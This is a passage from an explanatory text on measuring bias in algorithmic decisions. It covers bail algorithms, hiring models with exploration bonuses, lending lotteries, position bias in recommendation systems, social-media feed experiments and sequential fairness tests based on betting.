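Their measure of disparity compares people who would behave alike if released. About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, so the measure weights the gap in the third row by 0.39 and the gap in the fourth by 0.61. The result is 7.9 percentage points in favour of White defendants, or 76% of the raw gap of 10.4 points in the algorithm's recommendations. Judges' decisions had a smaller raw gap of 7.2 points. A related study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), attributed about two thirds of the judges'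 gap to unequal treatment of people with the same misconduct potential.

Most of the algorithm's disparity comes from people who would have committed misconduct. Among them, White defendants were more likely than Black defendants to be mistakenly recommended for release. Among people who would have behaved well, the gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone who counts only needless detention as a wrong could therefore conclude that the algorithm did little harm. As with COMPAS, another measure suggests a disparity in the opposite direction, since Black defendants had higher misconduct rates than White defendants with the same recommendation.

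A longer version of the paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), tests the design's main assumptions. If the calendar assigns judges at random, lenient judges should get the same kinds of defendants as other judges, and the researchers found no significant evidence that they did not. The estimated disparity changed little with the shape of the extrapolated curve. It was 8.6 points with a straight line, 8.0 with a quadratic, and 7.9 with a flexible curve that gives most weight to the most lenient judges. A simpler algorithm, modelled on a widely used bail tool, had a disparity of 6.7 points.

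Other assumptions are harder to check. One is that a judge affects misconduct only by deciding whether to release someone. If lenient judges also set easier conditions for release, more of the people they release may miss court, which would make the line too steep. New arrests are also an imperfect record of new crimes, as they were for COMPAS.

An estimate that used only released defendants would have been 1.2 points lower, so selective labels had little effect here. The effect could be larger in an audit of a hiring tool, because an employer may reject 95% of applicants, whereas New York's judges released nearly three quarters of defendants. The design could work in other places where chance determines who handles a case and successful applicants have a measurable outcome. Arnold and colleagues suggest using it to study police officers, benefits examiners and medical providers. It could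 not be used to audit a single program that makes every decision, because there would be no differences in leniency to compare.

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) use the same design to remove the measured disparity from an algorithm's inputs, and report that its predictions also become more accurate.

### When past bias favours the disadvantaged group

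Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that selective labels can cause a model trained on biased decisions to reverse the bias, contrary to the common assumption that the model will repeat it.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 applicants with identical CVs. In each group, 50 people come across well in conversation and have an 80% chance of succeeding in the job. The other 50 have a 40% chance. The database contains the CVs but not the conversations. A biased manager hires anyone from group A with at least a 40% chance of success but requires at least 60% from group B. The manager hires all 100 people from group A but only the 50 from group B who come across well. Of those hired, 60% succeed from group A and 80% from group B. A model trained on these results will predict that applicants from group B are more likely to succeed, although the two groups are equally able.

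For people with the same records,

success rate of those hired = success rate of all applicants + average advantage of those hired from unrecorded qualities.

Holding group B to a stricter standard raises the last term from 0 to 20 points in this example. Under Becker's outcome test, the same figures that lead the model to favour group B would be evidence that the manager was biased against that group.

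The effect depends on what the developer trains the model to predict.

| What the model predicts | Score for group A | Score for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, using only people the manager hired | 60% | 80% |
| Whether the manager would hire the person | 100% | 50% |
| Success, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 60% | 40% |

In the last two rows, the model inherits the manager's bias. Developers make both choices in practice because they can then use every application, including those with no known result. The pymetrics models, which learned to recognise people who already worked for the client, were closer to the second row than to the first.

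Rambachan and Roth checked the result with records of police stops in New York from 2008 to 2013. These records contain an outcome only for people the police searched, and bias means searching Black people on weaker suspicion. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and discarded some searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. As the bias grew, a model trained on the results of the remaining searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the search decision itself, or on data that counted every unsearched person as carrying nothing illegal, placed more Black people there.

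Reversal also requires the decision-maker to know something useful that is missing from the data. If the manager's decisions depended only on the CV, the people hired would have no unrecorded advantage. The outcome must also be accurate. If the same manager rates employees' performance and marks down group B, the ratings may cancel the effect. Removing group membership from the model can change the direction of the effect, unless other details reveal the group. The proof covers only prejudice in which the decision-maker judges ability correctly but applies a different standard to each group. Rambachan and Roth caution that stereotypes, or less accurate judgements about one group, might have other effects.

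A model can still be unfair when reversal occurs. It treats the group better than it would if past decisions had been less biased, but only because of a statistical error. The same mechanism can work against a group that a past manager favoured. If a manager held group B to a lower hiring standard, employees from that group would succeed less often, and the model would underrate later applicants from it.

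### A bonus for uncertainty

An employer can also gather the missing evidence by interviewing people it knows little about. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) test this idea on 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large US company. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and about a tenth of interviews led to a hire.

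The researchers built two models to choose whom to interview. The standard model ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model adds a bonus for applicants who differ from those the company has already interviewed:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus.

With a single characteristic x, the bonus is

|x − x̄| ÷ √Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average and the sum runs over past interviews. The full version does the same for many characteristics at once and allows for correlations between them.

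Suppose 100 of the 2,500 people the company has interviewed had a theatre degree. If x is 1 for theatre graduates and 0 for everyone else, x̄ is 0.04 and the square root is about 9.8. A theatre graduate then gains 1.96 × 0.96 ÷ 9.8, or about 0.19, and anyone else gains less than 0.01. A theatre graduate with an 8% predicted chance would score 0.27 and rank above an applicant without a theatre degree who has a 20% chance. After 300 more interviews with theatre graduates, the bonus for theatre graduates would fall by about half, and the company would know much better how many are worth hiring.

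| | Human recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired, among those selected | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Both models would have selected far more applicants the company wanted to hire, but they had opposite effects on racial diversity. The exploring model was not designed to increase diversity, but it selected more Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because it gave them slightly larger exploration bonuses on average.

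The hiring rates for the models are estimates because many of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. The first was to look only at applicants who had interviews. Those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired, while recruiters' apparent preferences had almost no relation to who was hired. This comparison could be unfair to recruiters, whose main contribution may have been to reject hopeless candidates.

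The estimates in the table therefore come from reweighting interviewed applicants to resemble the people each model selected. As in the lending example, this assumes that recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data. The assumption is more believable here than in most settings, because recruiters never met applicants and worked from a standardised online form. But they saw some details that the models lacked, such as the exact university.

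The remaining check relied on the company assigning applicants to recruiters at random, much as New York assigns judges. If recruiters were good at spotting quality that wasn't recorded, the applicants whom strict recruiters chose to interview should have been hired more often than those whom lenient recruiters chose, but they were not. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired, and those with high scores from the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

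This may be why the standard model shows no obvious bias reversal. Reversal can occur only if decision-makers base their choices on useful information that was not recorded, and these recruiters apparently did not do so.

A serious limitation of the comparison is that it measures quality by whether the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. If interviewers are biased, both models learn to select the applicants those interviewers favour. Performance ratings would be a partial check, but only 296 people in the training data had one. The study was also retrospective, so a model could learn from a person it selected only if a recruiter had interviewed that person. Neither model visibly improved over the 16 months.

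When the exploring model had no access to race, ethnicity and gender, 14% of the applicants it selected were Black or Hispanic. This was still a higher share than recruiters selected, though quality was slightly lower. Giving the standard model quotas that matched the applicant pool cut its hiring rate to about 10%. This may be partly because the quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to select about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, however strong the candidates were. The result is therefore weak evidence against more flexible quotas.

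The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, so it does not guarantee diversity in the long run. In simulations where Black applicants became steadily stronger, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the standard one. In other simulations, where a minority group became weaker, the exploring model sharply reduced the number of applicants it selected from that group.

### Accepting people at random

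A more direct way to learn about rejected people is to accept some of them by lottery. Suppose a group is ten times the size of group A in the earlier table, with 2,000 applicants. The lender accepts 1,200 of them, and 900 succeed. Because the other 800 have no outcome, the success rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. Now suppose the lender also accepts 100 of those 800 at random, and 40 succeed. The best estimate is that 40% of the 800, or 320 people, would succeed, which puts the whole group's success rate at 61%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Chance alone decides which of the 800 are accepted, so the estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about what the lender noticed in bank statements, conversations or anything else.

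Random acceptance can also expose a failure that ordinary monitoring misses. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) simulated a lender that starts with no record of a successful borrower from a group making up 15% of applicants. The model rejected everyone in the group, and retraining did not help because none of them ever got a loan and the chance to repay it.

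The lender's own figures overstated the model's accuracy, measured as how often it ranked a randomly chosen good borrower above a bad one. Accuracy was 67% across all applicants but 80% among those with known outcomes. When the lender began accepting 1% of rejected applicants at random, accuracy across all applicants rose to 74% over 12 rounds. The group's approval rate rose to about 15%, far below the 59% it reached when the original data were representative.

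Evidence about small groups may take much longer to collect. If a lender rejects 100 people per round, 1% of them belong to a small group, and the lottery accepts 1% of rejections, the lender can expect to make one loan to a rejected member of that group every 100 rounds. A lender with 100,000 rejections per round could expect 10 such loans per round. Favouring the people with the lowest scores in the lottery would speed this up for some groups, but it would direct loans to the people predicted to be most likely to default.

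Collecting this evidence loses the lender money on bad loans, and it can also harm borrowers. Chien and colleagues point out that people may take a loan offer as a sign that they can afford it. A borrower who then defaults may be unable to get credit for years. The benefit goes mostly to later applicants, who will be assessed by a model with better data. The lottery itself is also unfair, because two people with identical records get different answers and the lender can't give the rejected applicant a reason for the difference.

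How acceptable it is to randomise decisions depends on how a mistake affects people. An unnecessary interview takes up a few hours of a candidate's and an employer's time, and a random post in a news feed takes up a few seconds of a reader's. A random medical test may lead to needless treatment. In criminal justice, random release could endanger other people, and jailing someone because of a lottery would be worse. Chien and colleagues warn that randomising decisions based on predicted reoffending could violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The bail-judge design adds no new randomness, but it relies on an arbitrary difference in treatment that already exists.

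A lender can limit the harm by running the lottery only among people just below its cut-off, but then it learns nothing about those further down. Chien and colleagues also tested recourse, in which the lender tells rejected applicants what they would have to change to be approved. In the simulation described above, this raised the group's approval rate to 42%, on the generous assumption that everyone followed the advice. Recourse works best when the advice makes people more likely to repay. When the recommended changes improved only the score, true accuracy was 71%, compared with 76% for random acceptance. Recourse doesn't help people whose rejection depends on a characteristic they cannot change.

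## What do clicks reveal about a recommendation system?

Recommendation systems also have a version of the selective labels problem, because a news feed's records don't show whether someone would have clicked on a post that never appeared. Platforms have far more data than lenders do, since one user may scroll past hundreds of posts in a day, but nearly all of it concerns items that the system selected.

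A biased recommendation system may give some groups of users worse recommendations than others. It may also give less exposure to some groups of providers, the people and companies whose videos, articles or products it recommends. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies. The interviewees described balancing the interests of users and providers as one of their main difficulties.

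Suppose 800 of a platform's 1,000 users prefer videos by creators from group A and 200 prefer videos by creators from group B. A system that shows everyone what they prefer serves all its users equally well, but group A's creators get 80% of the views even if they make only half of the videos. To give each group's creators half of the views, the system would have to show 300 users videos they like less. Advertisers also provide content, and their interests may conflict with the creators'.

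Clicks are the usual evidence about both kinds of bias, because people click all the time and only occasionally tell a platform what they want. But a user clicks on an item only if the system shows it (exposure), the user notices it (attention), and the user wants to open it (preference). If videos by group B's creators get fewer clicks, viewers may like them less, or the system may have put them where few people look.

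### Position bias

People look at the top of a list more than the bottom. An item's position can affect its clicks more than its relevance does, according to *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025). The usual model of this position bias is

chance of a click = chance that the user sees the item × chance that a user who sees it clicks.

We can estimate the last term, the item's appeal, by dividing the click rate by the chance that the user saw the item.

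| | Chance that a user sees it | Click rate | Corrected appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 80% | 8% | 10% |
| Item 2 | 20% | 4% | 20% |

Item 2 gets half as many clicks, but it appeals to twice as large a share of the people who see it.

Joachims and two co-authors applied this idea to search results in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016). Their method, inverse propensity weighting, weights each click by 1 divided by the chance that the user saw the item. A click on item 1 counts as 1.25 clicks and a click on item 2 as 5, as in the earlier reweighting of borrowers.

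The correction depends on accurate estimates of how likely users are to see each item. If the true chance of seeing item 2 were 40%, its appeal would be 10%, no higher than item 1's. A platform can estimate these chances by randomly swapping items between positions and measuring how the clicks change. Without such swaps, the chances are harder to estimate because a good system puts the most relevant items at the top, so an analyst can't easily tell how many of their clicks are due to position. According to *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025), ignoring this link between relevance and position can make the corrected rankings worse.

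*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that most corrections assume an average user, although people browse differently. This can distort comparisons between groups of users. Suppose that 40% of group X scroll far enough to see the tenth item, but only 20% of group Y do. In both groups, 10% of those who see it click, so the click rates are 4% and 2%. An analyst who divides both rates by the average chance of seeing the item, 30%, would wrongly conclude that it appeals to 13% of group X and 7% of group Y, when the groups differ only in how far they scroll.

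The method fails completely for items the system never shows, as it does for applicants a lender never accepts. If a system has stopped showing one group's videos, for example, the records contain no clicks on them to reweight. The method is nearly as bad for an item that users see once in a thousand times, because a single click would count as a thousand.

### Videos inserted at random

A platform can fill this gap by showing some items at random, much as a lender can accept some rejected applicants by lottery. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. In some recommendation lists, the app replaced one randomly chosen video with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Every video in the pool was equally likely to be chosen, however low the system would have ranked it.

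The researchers compared these insertions with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos over 17 days in 2022. On average, users watched 34% of a video when the system chose it and 13% when the app inserted it at random. The system probably shows a video mostly to people who are likely to enjoy it, so the ordinary records describe a favourable audience. Differences in timing or position may also have contributed, but the data don't include each video's place in the list.

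These users saw 7,274 videos from the pool through random insertions. About a quarter of those videos (1,788) never appeared in the users' ordinary recommendations during the same period, so no weighting of these users' ordinary records could have estimated the videos' appeal.

The insertions also provide a way to test corrections. Across 38 categories of video, the ordinary records were off by about 19 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each user's usual level of watching, then set the overall average to match the random insertions. This cut the error by 80%, but most of the improvement came from resetting the overall average. The error in the differences between categories fell by only 21%, and the order of the categories did not reliably improve. An audit of bias towards providers depends on the differences between categories. If the categories were groups of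 creators, this correction could get the overall level nearly right and still misjudge the gap between two groups.

A more successful correction used nine days of insertions to measure the error separately for each category, then applied the results to the following eight days. The average error fell from 18.5 points to 2.5, compared with 5.3 when the same correction was applied to every category.

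Weighting can be inaccurate even when the analyst knows exactly how likely each item was to appear. In simulations where the system rarely showed some items, a few records with huge weights dominated the estimates, and 60,000 records carried about as much information as 3,200 equally weighted ones. The error was two and a half times that of the cruder adjustment for each user's usual level. It roughly halved with five times as many records, so weighting remains a reasonable choice for a very large platform.

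Only about half of the ordinary users had watched videos in enough categories to be included in the main comparison, and software had assigned those categories. People watched much less of the randomly inserted videos, which is why platforms limit how many they insert.

### Preference, exposure and clicks in a news app

A log of recommendations is an incomplete record of exposure and provides little evidence of attention. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared three kinds of record from a mobile news app for January to June 2026: the interests that 1,583 users had selected, 95,143 recommended articles and 17,512 clicks.

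Users' stated interests predicted their clicks only roughly. For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was among the interests they had selected. But when Park matched each user with someone else's interests at random, the figure was still 62%, because many people like the same popular categories. The match was worse for each user's top three categories, with a median overlap of 20%. Someone who selects politics, sport and business but mostly clicks on politics, health and travel has a 20% overlap, because one of the five categories is on both lists.

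The recommendations explained even less. Of the 11,440 clicks that Park could compare with a recommendation list for the same user and day, only 11.3% were on a listed article. About 9.1% would have matched if the app had filled each list at random from the articles it recommended to anyone that day. Most clicks (65%) came from headline sections. An auditor who examined only the recommendation lists would therefore miss how people reached most of the articles they clicked.

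The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of clicks. These raw totals exaggerate how narrowly users choose, because someone who clicks twice can cover at most two categories, while the same person's recommendations may cover ten. Park therefore compared each user's clicks with random samples of the same size from that user's recommendations. On one measure of variety, which runs from 0 to 1, the gap shrank to 0.03 among users with at least five clicks and to about 0.01 among those with at least ten. Clicks remained narrower when measured by the largest category's share, which was 7 percentage points higher in clicks than in the matched samples among the 251 users with the fullest records.

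These records can't show whether the app or its readers caused the remaining difference. An article on the list may never have appeared on the user's screen, and the log doesn't show whether the user got the list before or after clicking. A click doesn't show that anyone read the article. Park did not compare demographic groups, but such a comparison would have the same problems. If younger readers mostly used the personalised list and older readers mostly used the headlines, a bias in the list would mainly affect younger readers, and pooling the clicks of both groups could hide it.

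### Snap choices on Facebook

Even a click on something the user clearly saw may be poor evidence of what the user wants. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) starts from the psychological finding that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than careful ones. A person in a hurry may favour people of their own race without meaning to, and might disapprove of this on reflection. A system that learns from quick clicks would learn this habit as if it were a preference. The paper's theory predicts that the more automatic the behaviour in the training data, the more biased the system will be.

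Agan and colleagues first tested this in online experiments. Participants chose four films from a set of 42. Each film had a review under a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. Half of the participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. The rest had five minutes, were warned that time was short and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same group of other participants.

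| | People's own-group preference, unhurried | People's own-group preference, rushed | Algorithm's own-group advantage, unhurried | Algorithm's own-group advantage, rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (981 people) | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2 (753 White men) | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

In the first experiment, people were more likely to choose a film if its reviewer seemed to belong to their own group, and rushing roughly doubled the effect, as the theory predicts. The effect under rushing is clearly different from zero, but if both effects are about equally precise, the 1.7-point difference between them is not significant at the usual level. In the second experiment, the effect on people's choices was not significant with or without rushing, and it was smaller with rushing.

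The algorithms nevertheless showed the predicted pattern in both experiments. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes much of the noise that hides a small preference, and that ranking can then magnify that preference. Suppose ten films are identical except that five have own-group reviewers, and people choose those films 18% of the time and the others 17% of the time. An observer would hardly notice the difference, but an algorithm that sorts by predicted choices will put all five own-group films at the top, with an average position of 3, against 8 for the others. Ranking can also magnify a chance pattern that a model learns from its training data and applies to everyone, so a clear gap in the rankings doesn't prove that the people in the second experiment were prejudiced.

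Larger experiments could help to settle this. The trial registration *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025) describes two such experiments, with 1,600 White men each, but lists no results. One of them shortens the rushed condition to a minute. Each was designed to detect a difference of 2.1 points between the rushed and unhurried conditions, so either could miss a difference as small as the 1.7 points in the first experiment.

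Two Facebook features allowed a test of the theory outside the laboratory. News Feed ranked friends' posts, which people scroll past quickly, while People You May Know suggested people to add as friends, a decision with higher stakes. In a survey of 300 users, people reported behaving more deliberately with friend suggestions on all nine measures, so the theory predicts more bias in News Feed.

In the US audit, 662 users shared their screens in video calls. Research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in each person's feed and noted the apparent race of each poster. Participants rated each post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that participants wanted to see equally, those from people of the participant's own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average. For 436 participants, the assistants also recorded the first 60 friend suggestions. The audit detected no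 own-race advantage in these suggestions, and the data ruled out one larger than about 0.19 places.

An audit of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, found similar results. Posts from the user's own religious group ranked 1.11 places higher in News Feed. The estimate for friend suggestions was only about 0.2 places, but with so few participants the true figure could have been as high as 0.84.

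American participants rated posts from their own race about the same as other posts, so the gap in News Feed did not match what they said they wanted. Posts from participants' own group made up 45% of the ten posts they rated highest, 51% of the first ten posts in their feed, and 60% of the last ten posts they had reacted to. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", because the system gives other groups' posts less exposure and users then respond to them less often. However, only 104 people provided data on their reactions.

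The researchers conclude that News Feed learned a prejudice its users did not consciously hold. The contrast with friend suggestions supports this, but it could have other causes. The researchers acknowledge that the two systems differ in more than how carefully people use them. For example, friend suggestions may depend heavily on mutual friends, whereas News Feed may favour close friends, who are more likely to share a user's race. The News Feed gap remained when the researchers excluded family members, but close friendship could still contribute to it.

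The two audits also used different questions. Participants said how much they wanted to see each post, but for friend suggestions they said how familiar they were with the person. If people know more members of their own race, comparing equally familiar suggestions could remove some of the bias the audit was meant to detect. Both audits covered only the first 60 items, so if Facebook had filled the list of suggestions with people of the user's own race, the order within that list could still have looked fair.

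Participants might have hidden their prejudices when they rated posts. Agan and colleagues think this is unlikely because they never told participants that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 people they asked had guessed. It is harder to explain why a rating should count as a person's real preference and a click should not. The researchers concede that nobody can know someone's true preferences for certain. A person who trusts behaviour more than answers to an interviewer could conclude from the same data that News Feed gave people what they wanted. But the laboratory experiments assigned reviewers' names to films at random, so a name gave no information about the film, and a preference that grows when people are hurried is hard to describe as considered.

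### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Neither study can show what would have happened under a different system. Researchers can find that out by assigning people to systems at random. The social network X, formerly Twitter, lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid US users to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who completed the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

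Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |

The algorithm greatly reduced the exposure of news organisations and increased that of activists, which is evidence of unequal treatment of providers. It also boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones, although liberal posts remained nearly twice as common in the feeds of these participants, who included more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The comparison with a chronological feed doesn't show that the algorithm departs from a neutral standard, because a chronological feed favours accounts that post often.

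The next table shows participants' answers at the end of the study, grouped by the feed they had used before and the one they were assigned.

| | Chronological throughout | Chronological to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
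| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction on all three subjects. On an index combining them, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small for an individual but considerable for seven weeks on a different feed. Switching it on did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had also switched the algorithm off and found no political effects, which many readers took as evidence that feed algorithms don't influence politics.

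Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Participants who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off at that point would still see posts from those accounts. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed had presumably followed such accounts well before the study began.

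This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two results come from different people, and those who had already chosen the chronological feed were older, more often White and more likely to have a college education. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who change a setting may also differ in ways that no survey recorded.

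The table also shows what random assignment adds to logs. Without an experiment, an analyst could compare people who used the algorithmic feed throughout with people who used the chronological feed throughout. The algorithmic-feed users were 3.8 points more likely to consider the Trump investigations unacceptable and 7.6 points more likely to have an unfavourable view of Zelensky. These gaps are fairly close to the experimental effects of 5.5 and 7.4 points, but the analyst could not know that. The same gaps could have appeared if the algorithm had no influence and people with different politics preferred different feeds. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the feed, including traits that nobody measured.

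An experiment can also isolate the effect of one feature of a ranking. In a 2025 study described by Northeastern Global News, researchers reordered the X feeds of more than 1,200 people. Those who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points cooler.

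Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had limits that a platform's own test could avoid. The researchers had to rely mostly on participants to report whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and 85% said they had. Only about 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed, too few to compare groups of users reliably, although opinions seemed to change among Republicans and independents but not Democrats. The study also describes X as it was in 2023.

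### Audits by automated accounts

Outsiders who can't get a platform's records, or can't recruit its users, can create accounts and have software operate them. *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 160 such accounts. The 80 "male-coded" accounts mostly watched videos about cars, sport and gaming, and the 80 "female-coded" accounts mostly how-to, style and personal videos. News and politics made up 20% of every account's clicks. After ten initial videos, each account took 150 steps through YouTube's recommendations.

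| Last 50 steps | Female-coded accounts | Male-coded accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Political share of recommended videos | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Law and crime, as a share of political videos | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| Defence, as a share of political videos | 17.3% | 24.5% |
| Politically neutral, as a share of political videos | 70.9% | 63.3% |

The gap in law and crime is far too large to be due to chance. The gap in defence is less certain, because the study compared roughly 20 subject areas, and about one of them would show a gap that size by chance.

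The audit measured how YouTube responds to an interest in sport or style, because the two sets of accounts differed only in what they watched. Despite the study's title, it doesn't show that YouTube treats women and men differently. A woman who watches football would count as male-coded. Real men's and women's viewing habits also overlap far more than these accounts' did. If 70% of men and 40% of women had the male-coded habits, the gap of 3.8 points in political recommendations would shrink to 3.8 × (0.7 − 0.4), or about 1.1 points. Some people would still call that a gender bias, because women as a group would get different political news than men would. Others would say that the system was responding to people's interests, and the audit can't settle that disagreement.

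To find out whether a platform responds to gender itself, an auditor has to change the declared gender and keep the behaviour the same. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, did this on X in November 2024 with 1,120 accounts. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 written personas, deciding which posts to like, which authors to follow and which replies to read. The 80 accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some of them declared a different age, gender or location. If Y is what an account sees, s is the declared characteristic and π is the persona, the audit measures

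E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π].

The YouTube study changed only the behaviour. Many other audits change the declared characteristic and the behaviour together, so their results don't show which one the platform responded to.

Across all personas, declared age, gender and location made little difference to what X showed. Within individual personas, Morosini and colleagues found about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, in both directions. This suggests that X responds to these characteristics, but around half of the individual effects may be flukes, so basing a complaint on any one of them would be risky.

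*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes that audits using automated accounts are often hard to reproduce, go out of date quickly and rely on oversimplified users. According to *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025), only a comparison with real users can show whether the results apply to real people. A partial comparison exists for X. Morosini and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning posts and did not significantly amplify left-leaning ones, and Gauthier and colleagues found a similar imbalance in real users' feeds a year earlier. No comparable check exists for the effects of declared gender, because researchers can't randomly assign real people a gender and have them behave identically.

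## How can complaints and live decisions be tested for bias?

The audits of recommendation systems covered fixed periods, and the researchers analysed the results afterwards. A company that wants to catch bias in a live system has to keep checking as new decisions and complaints arrive, but ordinary statistical tests become unreliable when repeated.

### False alarms from weekly checks

Suppose a hiring tool treats two groups alike. Every Friday an analyst runs the z-test on all the applications so far, and raises an alarm the first time z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A single test would give a false alarm 5% of the time. Over 52 weeks, the chance of a false alarm is about 32%, because the measured gap between the groups varies randomly and each test is another opportunity for z to cross the threshold. If the checks continued forever, a false alarm would be certain. Testing each week's new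 applications separately would raise the chance over the year to 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²).

The analyst can compensate by making each test stricter than the last. One version halves the permitted error rate each time, starting at 2.5%, so that the tenth test uses about 0.005%. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%, but each later test needs stronger evidence to detect a real disparity.

### Testing by betting

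A sequential test stays valid however often anyone looks at the results. The one that Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) propose in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* works like a series of bets against the system. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and suspects that the tool favours group X. Applicants are compared in pairs, one from each group, in the order they arrive. If the tool selects only the applicant from X, the stake grows by a fraction λ. If it selects only the applicant from Y, the stake shrinks by the same fraction, and if it treats both alike, nothing changes:

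new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(x − y)],

where x and y are 1 for a selected applicant and 0 for a rejected one. The gambler has to choose λ before seeing the pair.

If both groups have the same selection rate, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average stake stays at $1 however the gambler bets. The stake also can't fall below zero. Its chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, because a gambler who could reach $20 more often than that, and then stopped, would have more than $1 on average. This result is called Ville's inequality. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the test.

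The time this takes depends on the gap.

| Selection rates | Only X selected | Only Y selected | Best fixed bet (λ) | Pairs needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 35% of pairs | 15% of pairs | 40% of the stake | about 73 |
| 50% and 45% | 27.5% of pairs | 22.5% of pairs | 10% of the stake | about 1,200 |

In the first row, a win multiplies the stake by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6. After 74 pairs with 26 wins, 11 losses and 37 ties, $1 has become about $23. The average wait comes from dividing the logarithm of 20 by the average growth in the logarithm of the stake:

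3.00 ÷ (0.35 × ln 1.4 + 0.15 × ln 0.6) = 3.00 ÷ 0.041 = about 73.

Detecting a gap a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many pairs, because the number needed is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the gap.

Nobody knows the best bet in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and adjust it after each pair. Their rule can also switch to betting that the tool favours Y. Learning the right bet takes time, so the wait is longer than the table shows, but the limit on false alarms holds for any rule that sets each bet using only past results.

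They compared the betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data, using models that had unequal error rates. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was faster in a few cases, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. The version that halves the permitted error rate was usually slower than the betting test. The comparisons replayed stored datasets, so they are good evidence about the statistics but not about how a company would respond to an alarm.

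### Small groups and small gaps

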